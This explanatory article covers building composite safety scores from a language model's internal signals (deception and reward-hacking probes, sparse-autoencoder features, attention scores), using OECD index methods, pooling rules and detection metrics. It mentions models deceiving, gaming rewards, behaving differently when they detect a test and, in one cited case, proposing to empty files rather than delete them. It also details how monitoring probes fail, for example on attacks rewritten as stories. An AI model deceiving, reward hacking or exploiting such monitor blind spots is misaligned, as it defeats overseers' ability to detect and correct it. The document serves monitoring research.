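# Combining a model's internal signals into one safety score

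## Internal signals and composite scores

A composite safety score is a single number that the developers or overseers of an AI system calculate from several measurements of the model's inner workings. These measurements come from interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. They draw on the model's activations, the lists of numbers a language model computes as it turns input text into output text. The best-documented methods for combining different kinds of measurements come from the statistics of country rankings, where people have long done this and argued about the results.

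A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own activation vector, typically several thousand numbers long, which users don't see. The more familiar way to watch a model is with a text monitor, a second language model that checks the first one's inputs and outputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that a text monitor about as capable as the model it checks may double the cost of running the system. Obtaining activations takes almost no extra computation, because the model has to compute them anyway. A monitor on activations can also score every token as the model produces it and flag harm in the middle of a reply, as *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) explains.

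Activations may also hold information that the text lacks. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running such monitors on live models, cites experiments in which researchers used activations to tell whether a model treated a statement as true. It also cites experiments in which they detected a planted backdoor from a single direction in the model's activation space.

### Attention heads, features and probes

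Each layer contains a number of attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. For every token i, a head computes a weight a(i, j) for each token j up to that point. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they work like shares of a budget. A head score takes one starting token and one stretch of text and adds up the weights between them:

head score = sum of a(i, j) over all tokens j in the stretch

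Suppose the last token of a user's request puts attention weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10 on the three tokens of a developer's instruction. The head score for that instruction is their sum, 0.20, and the remaining 0.80 is on other tokens. A high weight does not prove influence. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), a survey of nearly 70 works, says the use of attention weights came from the intuition that a higher weight means greater importance, and it describes later methods that include other parts of the network to give a more faithful account.

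A feature is a direction in activation space that responds to a recognisable concept. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions d from a very large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

For any given token, nearly all the coefficients f are zero. The number a feature yields is its coefficient, which has no fixed upper limit. *White-Box Interpretability*, a page of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes feature 96,697, labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The feature became active on words such as "dishonest" as the model proposed to empty some files instead of deleting them. The label summarizes the passages on which the feature is active, and the mathematics does not guarantee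 that it is right.

A probe is a small classifier that developers train on a model's activations to detect one property, such as deception. The simplest kind, which Alain and Bengio introduced in 2016, is linear. It has one weight for each number in the activation vector, plus a constant:

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. To find w and b, the builder collects transcripts labelled, for example, as deceptive or honest, and runs an optimiser that adjusts them until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Kramár and colleagues take the activations from a layer in the middle of the model, and their simplest probe averages the linear score over all the tokens of a prompt.

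A sparse autoencoder can find concepts that nobody thought to look for because it is trained without labels. Training a probe requires many labeled examples, and the probe also learns any quirks in them.

### Too many numbers, and a decision to make

Llama 2 7B, a small model by present standards, has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, or 1,024 heads in all. On a transcript of 1,000 tokens, each head produces about half a million weights, for a total of about 500 million. Feature dictionaries also produce a lot of data. A feature numbered 96,697 implies a dictionary of at least roughly that many features, each with a value for every token. Lee and colleagues say that monitoring all the heads of a large model "can be overwhelming", and that researchers therefore fall back on simple summaries such as the mean or the maximum.

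Even a few signals have to be combined, because they inform yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a server should stop generating a reply or whether a company should release a new version. Turning several readings into one of two actions requires a rule, usually a threshold on a single number. An overseer who has only the separate readings will still combine them, but by eye and probably inconsistently from day to day. A written formula at least lets other people see how the readings are combined and object to it.

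### Composite indicators

Builders of country indices face the same task. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) prepared a guide to it, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). The handbook defines a composite indicator as a single index compiled from individual indicators on the basis of an underlying model. It cites a review that had counted more than 160 such indicators by 2006.

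Its running example is the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators, including patents per head, telephones, electricity use and mean years of schooling. Adding patents to years of schooling requires first choosing a common scale and relative weights. Adding a share of attention to a feature's activation requires the same choices.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* describes an ideal sequence of ten steps for building a composite indicator. The right-hand column below applies each step to a model's internal signals.

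| Step | What the builder does | With internal signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Theoretical framework | Defines the concept and its parts | Says which dangers "safety" covers |
| 2. Data selection | Picks sound, relevant indicators | Picks the probes, features and heads |
| 3. Missing data | Fills gaps and records how reliable the filling is | Handles a feature that exists for one model version and not the next |
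| 4. Multivariate analysis | Checks which indicators move together | Finds two probes that measure the same thing |
| 5. Normalisation | Puts indicators on a common scale | Reconciles attention shares with unbounded activations |
| 6. Weighting and aggregation | Decides what counts for how much, and whether good can offset bad | The same |
| 7. Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis | Rebuilds the index under other choices | Checks whether the safer model stays the safer model |
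| 8. Back to the data | Breaks the score into its parts | Shows which signal drove the result |
| 9. Links to other indicators | Compares the index with other measures | Compares it with observed behaviour |
| 10. Visualisation | Presents the result clearly | Builds the report or dashboard |

The order of the steps is not completely strict. The authors stress that choices in one step affect others, so a builder also has to check that the choices fit together.

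The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* gives arguments for and against composite scores without settling the dispute. In favour, a composite summarises a complex situation for decision-makers. It is easier to interpret than many separate indicators, readers can follow it over time, and it helps the public hold governments to account. Against, a badly built composite misleads, and even a good one invites simplistic conclusions. People can choose indicators and weights to support a policy they already want. A composite can also hide a serious failing in one dimension, and it leaves out whatever is hard to measure, and both of these problems apply fully to AI models.

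The same source also quotes an older division of the field into aggregators and non-aggregators. Aggregators hold that a combined score captures something real and gets attention that a table never would. Non-aggregators would stop at a good set of indicators, and they object mainly to the "arbitrary nature of the weighting process". The objection applies less to gross domestic product, which adds up very different goods, because relative prices supply the weights. Deception and reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring without doing the task properly) have no market prices, so the weights for a safety score have to come from somewhere else.

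### Detectors and indices

Where the internal signals can come from depends on what the score is for. A detector scores one transcript, or one moment in it, so that someone can block the reply or send it to a reviewer. An index scores a whole model or version, which lets people compare two models, or this month's version with last month's.

Builders can test a detector by running it on transcripts that people have judged harmful or harmless and counting its mistakes. They can fit the weights to the same kind of data. An index can't be tested this way, because nobody has a list of models with their true degrees of safety. The OECD handbook, which is almost entirely about indices, offers a softer standard for them, which is whether the index fits its intended purpose and whether peers accept it.

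The share of a model's test transcripts that a detector flags can be used in an index describing the model. *Evaluation Awareness*, another page of the notes on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in 6.5% of turns in a behavioural audit, internal signals suggested that the model represented the situation as a test although its output did not mention one. But an error rate that is tolerable in a detector can make the index misleading. If the detector misfires more on one model's writing style than on another's, the index will rank the two models wrongly, and adding more transcripts will not correct the ranking.

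Single-score detectors are in production. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, the company's main language model. Each probe reduces many tokens to one score for one kind of harm, which is simpler than merging different kinds of signal. During training, Anthropic similarly used an automated pipeline to sample transcripts and monitor features for reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress, according to *Section 4b* of the same notes.

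No developer appears to publish a single score for a whole model that combines its internal signals, though the evidence for this comes only from Anthropic's documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compares models on a "misaligned behavior" score averaged over about 4,100 test sessions, but a judge model assigns that score from the transcripts, not activations.

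*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the closest thing to an index of internal signals, which appears in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores the internal readouts from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect a state to a concrete choice the model made. For evaluation awareness, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic reports these shares separately for each dimension.

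Academics have gone further. Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)*, run safe and unsafe prompts through a model and measure how cleanly the two groups of activations separate. They combine two standard measures of clustering. The Xie–Beni index (XBI) divides the spread within the groups by the squared distance between their centres, so lower is better. The Calinski–Harabasz index (CHI) compares the spread between groups with the spread within them, so higher is better:

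AQI = λ · (1/XBI) + (1 − λ) · CHI, with λ = 0.5 by default

Even with equal weights, CHI dominates AQI. For two groups of equal size, the definitions reduce CHI to (n − 2)/4 times 1/XBI, where n is the number of prompts. On the paper's own test set of 10,000 prompts, CHI is about 2,500 times as large as 1/XBI and carries the same information, so no choice of λ can change how two models rank. Both terms also summarise the same activations, so even AQI is not an example of merging a probe, a feature and a head score.

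### Threshold, false positive rate and AUROC

Nine invented transcripts are enough to define three terms that describe how well a detector works. The detector scores the four harmful transcripts 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five harmless ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

The threshold is the score above which the detector flags a transcript. The false positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags.

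| Threshold | Harmful transcripts flagged | Harmless transcripts flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 40% |

Each step down in the threshold catches one more harmful transcript and wrongly flags one more innocent user. The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases missed, here 50%, 25% and 0%. Choosing a threshold means judging how bad each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues choose the one that minimises a weighted sum of the two error rates, giving most weight to false alarms on benign requests.

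AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful transcript scores higher than a random harmless one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The harmful transcripts with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore all five harmless ones, the one with 0.6 outscores four, and the one with 0.3 outscores three. That makes 17 of 20 pairs, an AUROC of 0.85. Random scoring would get 0.5 on average and a perfect detector 1. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but a detector in use runs at one threshold, and AUROC does not measure how many false alarms it will raise there.

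### Two models, two verdicts

This example uses two invented models and four signals: a probe for deception, a feature for evaluation awareness, an attention-head score and a probe for reward hacking. Each signal is averaged over the same test transcripts and scaled from 0 to 1, with higher values more worrying.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Evaluation-awareness feature | 0.20 | 0.40 |
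| Attention-head score | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Reward-hacking probe | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| **Mean** | **0.35** | **0.40** |
| **Maximum** | **0.90** | **0.40** |

For the same readings, A scores as the safer model under the mean, but B scores as much safer under the maximum. This is because A's three low values offset its 0.90 only in the mean. A developer who holds back any model with a score above 0.50 would hold back neither model using the mean, but would hold back A using the maximum.

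## Deciding what the score measures and which signals belong in it

The comparison of models A and B took its four signals as given. Choosing signals belongs to the first two steps of the OECD sequence, in which builders should decide what they want to measure before looking at which indicators exist. With internal signals, teams are tempted to start from what they already have. A team with a deception probe from an earlier project and a list of labelled features may end up defining "safety" as whatever those detect.

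### Writing the definition first

A workable definition is short. It names the behaviour, the unit that the score describes, the decision it serves, and the evidence that would show the score to be wrong. For a deception detector it might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model asserts something that contradicts the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt rewards lying |
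| Exclusions | Jokes, fiction and role-play that the user asked for |
| Unit | One reply |
| Decision | Whether a person reviews the transcript |
| Evidence against the score | At a threshold that flags 1% of honest replies, it catches fewer than half of the lies |

Whether a probe passes or fails can depend on which falsehoods the definition of deception excludes. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two published deception probes for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on answers in the voice of a 14th-century peasant with false beliefs typical of the time. They labelled the answers honest because the character isn't trying to fool anyone. One of the probes flagged 96% of them, which they count as a failure. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had the same model play similar characters, including a medieval physician.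 They labelled the falsehoods as lies because users see the same wrong information whatever the reason for it. Their copy of the same probe separated those falsehoods from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.94, which counts as a success. Both definitions are defensible, but a builder needs to choose one before judging whether the probe works.

The definition should also specify the measuring procedure. Gupta and colleagues rescored identical model outputs with different judge models and different rules for borderline scores, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), which compares five benchmarks, attributes more of the variation in scores to the choice of scorer than to the choice of prompts. Both results concern visible text, but they also matter for probes trained on activations, because the labels often come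 from the same sort of judge.

### Signs of one state, or parts of a whole

Whether a builder may drop or swap a signal depends on how the signals relate to the thing they measure. In reflective measurement, one hidden state causes all the signals, as the temperature of a bath causes the readings of several thermometers in it. In formative measurement, the signals are parts that together make up the construct, as rent, food and transport make up a household's living costs. da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, give an equation for each:

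reflective: xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

formative: η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + γₙxₙ + ζ

Here xᵢ is the i-th signal and η is the construct. In the reflective equation, λᵢ is how strongly the hidden state shows up in the signal, and εᵢ is the signal's own error. In the formative equation, γᵢ is the signal's coefficient. The last term, ζ, is the part of the construct that the signals leave out, according to *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025).

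If five deception probes all respond to one internal state, they are reflective, and removing one makes the score noisier but doesn't change what it measures. When the probes' errors are independent and equally large, the average of five has one fifth of the error variance of a single probe. If the errors correlate at 0.5, as they might when the probes share training data, the average has three fifths of a single probe's error variance.

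Deception, reward hacking and evaluation awareness are formative parts of a safety score, so dropping one changes what the score measures. In the earlier example, removing the reward-hacking probe lowers model A's maximum from 0.90 to 0.20 while model B's stays at 0.40, so A is then the safer model under both the maximum and the mean. Evaluation awareness fits least well of the three, because it harms nobody by itself and mainly makes other test results harder to trust. A builder could reasonably report it alongside the score instead, as long as they state this in the score's definition.

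Deception probes probably don't all measure the same underlying state. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) covers 16 types of deception. The choice of system prompt, the instructions that set up a probe's honest and dishonest examples, explained 70.6% of the variance in probe performance, while the training data explained 2.5%. The paper concludes that probes detect particular kinds of deceptive intent, and it advises organisations to decide which kinds they care about, such as concealing capabilities or giving misleading explanations. If that is right, "deception" is itself formative, and a score without the concealment probe would no longer cover concealment.

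Correlations can rule out the reflective model but can't establish it. If errors are independent, the reflective equation makes the covariance of signals i and j equal to λᵢλⱼ times the variance of η, so signs of one state must be correlated, and probes that aren't correlated are measuring different things. Correlated probes may still measure distinct parts of the score, since one training run could raise both deception and reward hacking.

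### Tests for admitting a signal

At a minimum, a signal should predict labelled behaviour at a threshold that someone would use in practice. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%.

The labels need as much care as the threshold. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a procedure in which researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question ten times in a neutral setting and keep the question only if all ten answers agree. They then add a hint that pushes the model towards another answer, and sample up to 16 replies to find an honest and a deceptive one. Researchers instead train many probes on examples labelled by the instruction the model was given, "be honest" or "be deceptive". *The Truth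 Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that such probes do not rank a model's actual lies consistently, and that they could distinguish the two instructions even on inserted text that made no claim.

A probe can also get the labels right by responding to keywords or framing. Gupta and colleagues tested their two probes on sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only" and an actor's recital of a liar's lines, all honest material that resembles deception. The probes flagged 87% to 100% of these examples as deceptive, but fewer than 36% of translations and paraphrases of lies.

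von Klinski and colleagues looked for the source of such errors in the training data. The table shows, as AUROCs, how well four existing probes and one that they built rank true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
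| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Honest and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Simple true and false facts in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Under "different prompts", the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from a character such as a flat-earther, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character. When both answers followed the same character prompt, that clue was gone and two probes fell below chance. For the last column, the researchers requested answers in a specific format, such as the sum of 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared a right answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. The four existing probes nearly always scored the wrong answer in the requested format as more truthful.

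The researchers designed the bottom row's training data to remove this confusion, so its 0.98 under the same prompt is better evidence than its perfect score in the last column. But on another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three of their tests for misleading clues and still scored 0.17 under that prompt, so there are evidently clues that nobody has identified yet.

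Even a modest change from the training data can make a probe perform much worse. Von Klinski and colleagues trained one probe on bare true and false statements and another on the same statements placed in a chat. When true and false answers had different prompts, the probe trained on chats scored 0.90 and the one trained on bare statements scored 0.63.

A signal that points the wrong way is easy to fix if somebody checks its direction. One existing probe, which uses the difference in activations between "Yes" and "No" as answers to "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.20 on the same test, so reversing its sign would give 0.80. But no single sign works for a signal whose direction changes between datasets. Signals that point in opposite directions cancel out when averaged. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a composite of three refusal benchmarks, one of which rewards models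 for answering harmless requests that look harmful. The average correlation among the three was −0.18.

A stronger test is to change the signal and see whether the behaviour changes. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Arditi and colleagues, who removed one direction from the activations of several open models. The models stopped refusing harmful requests, and their general abilities stayed about the same. A detector doesn't need this kind of evidence, because the best direction for predicting a behaviour may differ from the best one for steering it. Gupta and colleagues think failed steering weakens a causal claim but doesn't make the signal less useful for detection. Anyone who claims that a score shows why a model misbehaves does need evidence from an intervention.

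### How reliable feature labels are

Features need a further check, because a language model usually writes their labels and there is no correct label to compare them with. The model reads passages that activate a feature and summarises what they have in common. A language model then typically grades the label by using it to predict which other passages activate the feature. This grade is called an interpretability score.

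Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a model on labels from Neuronpedia, a public library of features. They judged that the labels varied substantially in reliability, so they had a language model score how coherent the pattern in each feature's passages was, how specific the label was and how consistently the passages supported it. They kept only labels that met a set standard, and they caution that agreement with even these labels does not prove an explanation correct.

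In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three experts sort all 16,384 features in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. By the experts' counts, 45% to 51% of the features had faithful explanations. These percentages are uncertain because each expert gave a final category by hand to only about 100 features, and a classifier extended the judgements to the rest.

Their comparison of people with automated scores is more informative. It uses 233 features that at least one expert had judged by hand and one author then relabelled with a language model's help. Automated sorting, which applied fixed cut-offs mainly to interpretability scores, identified 10% of the features that had no coherent pattern and classed 58% of them as well explained. It scored 0.36 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights each category equally and has a maximum of 1. Single experts scored 0.37 to 0.41, and the three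 together scored 0.62.

*From Input to Output* (2026) reports more encouraging results for automated scores. Two researchers who could not see the scores rated an automated agent's interpretations of 40 features. One agreed with the score's pass-or-fail result on 38 features, and the other on 37. But they rated only the plausibility of finished interpretations, whereas Kim and colleagues' experts could also decide that a feature had no pattern to interpret.

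A good average for a dictionary is weak evidence about the particular features in a score. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, sampled over 28,000 features from more than 600 sparse autoencoders. They gave a language model each feature's label and asked it to rank three passages by how strongly they activated the feature. Guessing would get the full order right 17% of the time. The model got it right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contribute most to the total activation, and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, but a plain average over all features does not show it.

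People have time to check every feature in a safety score that uses a dozen of them. In Kim and colleagues' study, experts took less than a minute per feature to judge an explanation. Checkers should read the passages before the proposed explanation, because the one expert who looked at the explanations first later had to reverse three judgements.

### Counting one danger three times

Suppose four signals pass these tests: three deception probes trained on mostly the same data (P1, P2 and P3) and one reward-hacking probe (R). If each gets a weight of one quarter, deception makes up three quarters of the score, even though nobody chose that weighting. The OECD handbook notes that, in general, two indicators of the same thing with weights w₁ and w₂ give that thing a weight of w₁ + w₂.

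The remedy is to group signals that measure the same thing into a block, average within each block, and then average across the blocks. Here each deception probe gets a weight of 1/6 and R gets 1/2. The change can reverse a ranking, as it does for these two invented models:

| | Each deception probe | Reward-hacking probe | Score, equal signals | Score, equal blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
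| Model D | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

C looks safer when each signal counts equally, and D looks safer when each danger does.

A correlation matrix helps to find the blocks. The builder computes the correlation between every pair of signals across the test transcripts, with results such as these:

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| P2 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
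| P3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.08 |
| R | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 1 |

The three deception probes plainly belong together, but R is almost uncorrelated with them. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of whether several items form one scale, would hide this difference. For k standardised signals with an average correlation of r, alpha equals k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r). Here the four signals have an average correlation of 0.525, which gives an alpha of 0.82, and many researchers would accept that as a coherent scale.

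The matrix is worth computing again on honest transcripts alone. On a mixed set, any two deception probes that work will correlate, because both score higher on the deceptive transcripts. On honest transcripts, a high correlation means the probes will raise false alarms together.

No correlation cut-off settles whether two signals are duplicates, so the builder also has to consider what each one means. The OECD handbook illustrates this with two indicators of e-business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website, which had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. They could measure the same thing twice, or they could measure two different aspects of adopting the technology.

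Features can also duplicate each other without correlating. Zhang and Wang describe two features with similar directions, one active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In their sample, the features were active on 316 and 57 tokens, with only 7 in common. Yet adding either direction to the model's activations raised the score of the same test word by a similar amount. In a correlation matrix, the two would look like separate signals, so a builder should also compare directions. Such fragments should be added together into one signal, because dropping one would lose the contexts it covers.

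### When a signal is missing

Some signals will be missing for some models or transcripts. A new model version may lack a feature that the old one had, or a probe may fail on transcripts above a certain length. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) scores ten models on seven indicators and estimates 13 of the 70 values because they were missing.

Replacing a missing value with zero is the worst option. On a scale where higher is more worrying, zero is the best possible reading, so a broken probe makes the model look safer. Suppose a model scores 0.40 for deception and 0.40 for evaluation awareness, and its missing reward-hacking score would have been 0.80. Its true mean is 0.53, but replacing the missing score with zero lowers the mean to 0.27. A developer who holds back models above 0.50 would then release this one.

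Averaging the two remaining signals gives 0.40, but that score no longer covers reward hacking. It is more honest to set the missing signal to 0 and then to 1, and report the resulting range, here 0.27 to 0.60. The limit of 0.50 falls inside that range, so the score can't support a decision until somebody restores the signal.

Estimating a missing value is safer within a reflective block. If P2 is missing, P1 and P3 predict it well, but none of the deception probes can be used to estimate R. The OECD handbook favors methods that generate several plausible values for each gap, because the spread between them reflects the uncertainty. Most such methods assume that whether a value is missing does not depend on the value itself, and no statistical test can confirm this. The assumption is often doubtful for AI systems. If a probe fails on the longest agent transcripts, and long tasks offer the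 most chances to cheat, the missing readings may be the worst ones.

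## Reducing each signal over tokens and layers

The examples so far gave each probe one score per transcript. In practice, a probe produces a score at every token, and a builder can train one at every layer. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, so a deception signal on a 1,000-token transcript can amount to 80,000 values. The builder has to reduce these to one number before combining the deception signal with others, and a poor choice of reduction can lose the signal completely.

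### Seven pooling rules

Researchers call the reduction over tokens "pooling". Here, xₜ is the activation vector at token t, sₜ is the probe's score there, and n is the number of tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) defines six of the rules below. The moving average comes from *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues.

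| Rule | Score for the transcript |
|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n |
| Maximum | The largest sₜ |
| Last token | sₙ |
| Moving average | The largest eₜ, where eₜ = α·sₜ + (1 − α)·eₜ₋₁ and e₀ = 0 |
| Windowed maximum | The largest mean of k consecutive scores |
| Softmax weighting | Σ aₜ·sₜ, where aₜ = exp(sₜ/φ) / Σ exp(sᵤ/φ) |
| Attention pooling | Σ aₜ·(v·xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σ exp(q·xᵤ) |

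In the moving average, α sets how quickly earlier scores lose influence. Softmax weighting gives more weight to tokens with higher scores, and the temperature φ sets how much more. A very large φ gives the plain mean, and a very small one gives the maximum. Attention pooling uses two trained vectors, q for how much each token counts and v for what it contributes. Sparse-autoencoder coefficients also need to be pooled, and *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) applies the same kind of rule to them as to activations.

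Two invented transcripts have 1,000 tokens each. In the harmful one, ten consecutive tokens near the middle score 0.95 and the other 990 score 0.05. In the harmless one, a single token, perhaps the name of a poison in a history essay, scores 0.97 and the other 999 score 0.05.

| Rule | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.059 | 0.051 |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Last token | 0.05 | 0.05 |
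| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Best ten-token window | 0.95 | 0.142 |
| Softmax weighting, φ = 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Softmax weighting, φ = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The mean ranks the harmful transcript above the harmless one, but only by 0.008. A harmless transcript whose ordinary tokens score 0.06 instead of 0.05 would have a higher mean than the harmful one. The maximum and softmax weighting at the lower temperature both rank the harmless transcript higher. Only the window and the moving average separate the two by enough to set a reliable threshold.

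The window does so well partly because it is exactly as long as the harmful passage. With a window of 40 tokens, the scores are 0.275 and 0.073. The harmful example still scores higher, but a threshold of 0.5 would now miss it. Choosing a window length therefore means guessing how long harmful passages are.

The result also depends on whether the builder applies σ, which maps raw scores to values between 0 and 1, before or after pooling. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues apply it to each token before taking the moving average, whereas Kramár and colleagues pool the raw scores and then apply it. Raw scores have no upper limit, so one extreme token can dominate a window's average. Suppose nine tokens have a raw score of −2.94, which σ turns into 0.05, and a tenth has 40. Averaging first gives 1.35, which σ turns into 0.79. Applying σ first gives an average of 0.145.

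"Max pooling" can mean two different calculations. McKenzie and colleagues take the highest token score. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes taking the highest value across tokens in each dimension of the activation vector, which produces a new vector for the probe to score. If two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) and the probe adds the two numbers, each token scores 3, so the first method gives 3. The second method produces the vector (3, 3), which scores 6, although no token had that activation.

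### When the choice matters

Pooling makes little difference on short texts when the property is present throughout. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 properties of text, such as academic tone and hedging, in three open models. Most passages had 300 to 500 tokens. The best rule, which uses windows, had an average AUROC of 0.780, against 0.764 for the last token. Changing how the probe's direction was computed made a difference of 0.15, almost ten times as much. But the averages include six properties that nearly any rule could detect and several that no rule could. On the six properties of medium difficulty, the best rule beat the last token by 0.04 to 0.11.

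McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations, using layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B, and tested them on six quite different datasets. Attention pooling, softmax weighting and the mean did best, and differed little. The last token did consistently badly. The maximum and the windowed maximum were also weaker, except on one medical dataset, where they did nearly as well as the best methods. This is probably because the stakes usually depend on the whole conversation, while in some medical records a few words determine them.

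Safety teams often face the opposite case, a short harmful request inside a long harmless document. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes to recognise prompts about biological weapons and compared them with separate classifiers of several sizes. Their mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which uses about 0.6% as much compute as the largest. Their moving-average probe performed like a classifier using between 2% and 9% as much compute as the largest, and because both probes were trained in the same way, the whole improvement came from the pooling rule.

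Kramár and colleagues tested on much longer prompts, with harmless ones that averaged over 900,000 tokens and cyberattack requests hidden in similarly long ones. They set every threshold using short prompts.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention pooling | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention pooling in training, maximum in use | 0.0% | 44.0% |
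| Attention pooling within ten-token windows, then the maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention pooling, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The mean and the maximum fail here just as they did on the invented transcripts. Attention pooling fails too. It can learn to give irrelevant tokens very little weight, but never zero, so their combined weight grows with the length of the prompt. Suppose each of ten harmful tokens gets about 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. The ten get 97% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 3% in a prompt of a million.

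Adding long prompts to the training data solves this, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The windowed design performs nearly as well after training on short prompts only, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments. However, the windowed design missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, while the linear moving-average probe missed 14%. But the moving-average probe flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so few developers would want it as their only monitor.

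Using one pooling rule in training and another in deployment can also hurt performance, as the 44% in the table suggests. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a milder case, in which a direction fitted at the last token lost up to 0.10 AUROC when scored by its maximum over all tokens, with a drop in all six comparisons. Anthropic's moving-average probe also combines two rules but works well, so builders have to test the combination they intend to deploy.

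### Keeping one word from raising the alarm

A monitor that scores a reply as the model writes it has less room for error, because one false alarm at any token stops the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic handles this in a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system averages the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens in training and switches to a moving average in use, which only requires storing one number between tokens.

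Training is also difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange between user and model, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to describe a weapon. If every token counts equally in training, the scores for the shared paragraph drift towards 0.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore weight each token's error by a softmax of its score. Tokens that score as harmless then count for almost nothing, while a token that scores as clearly harmful in a harmless exchange counts heavily. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, the probe with both changes let the fewest through and the probe with neither let the most.

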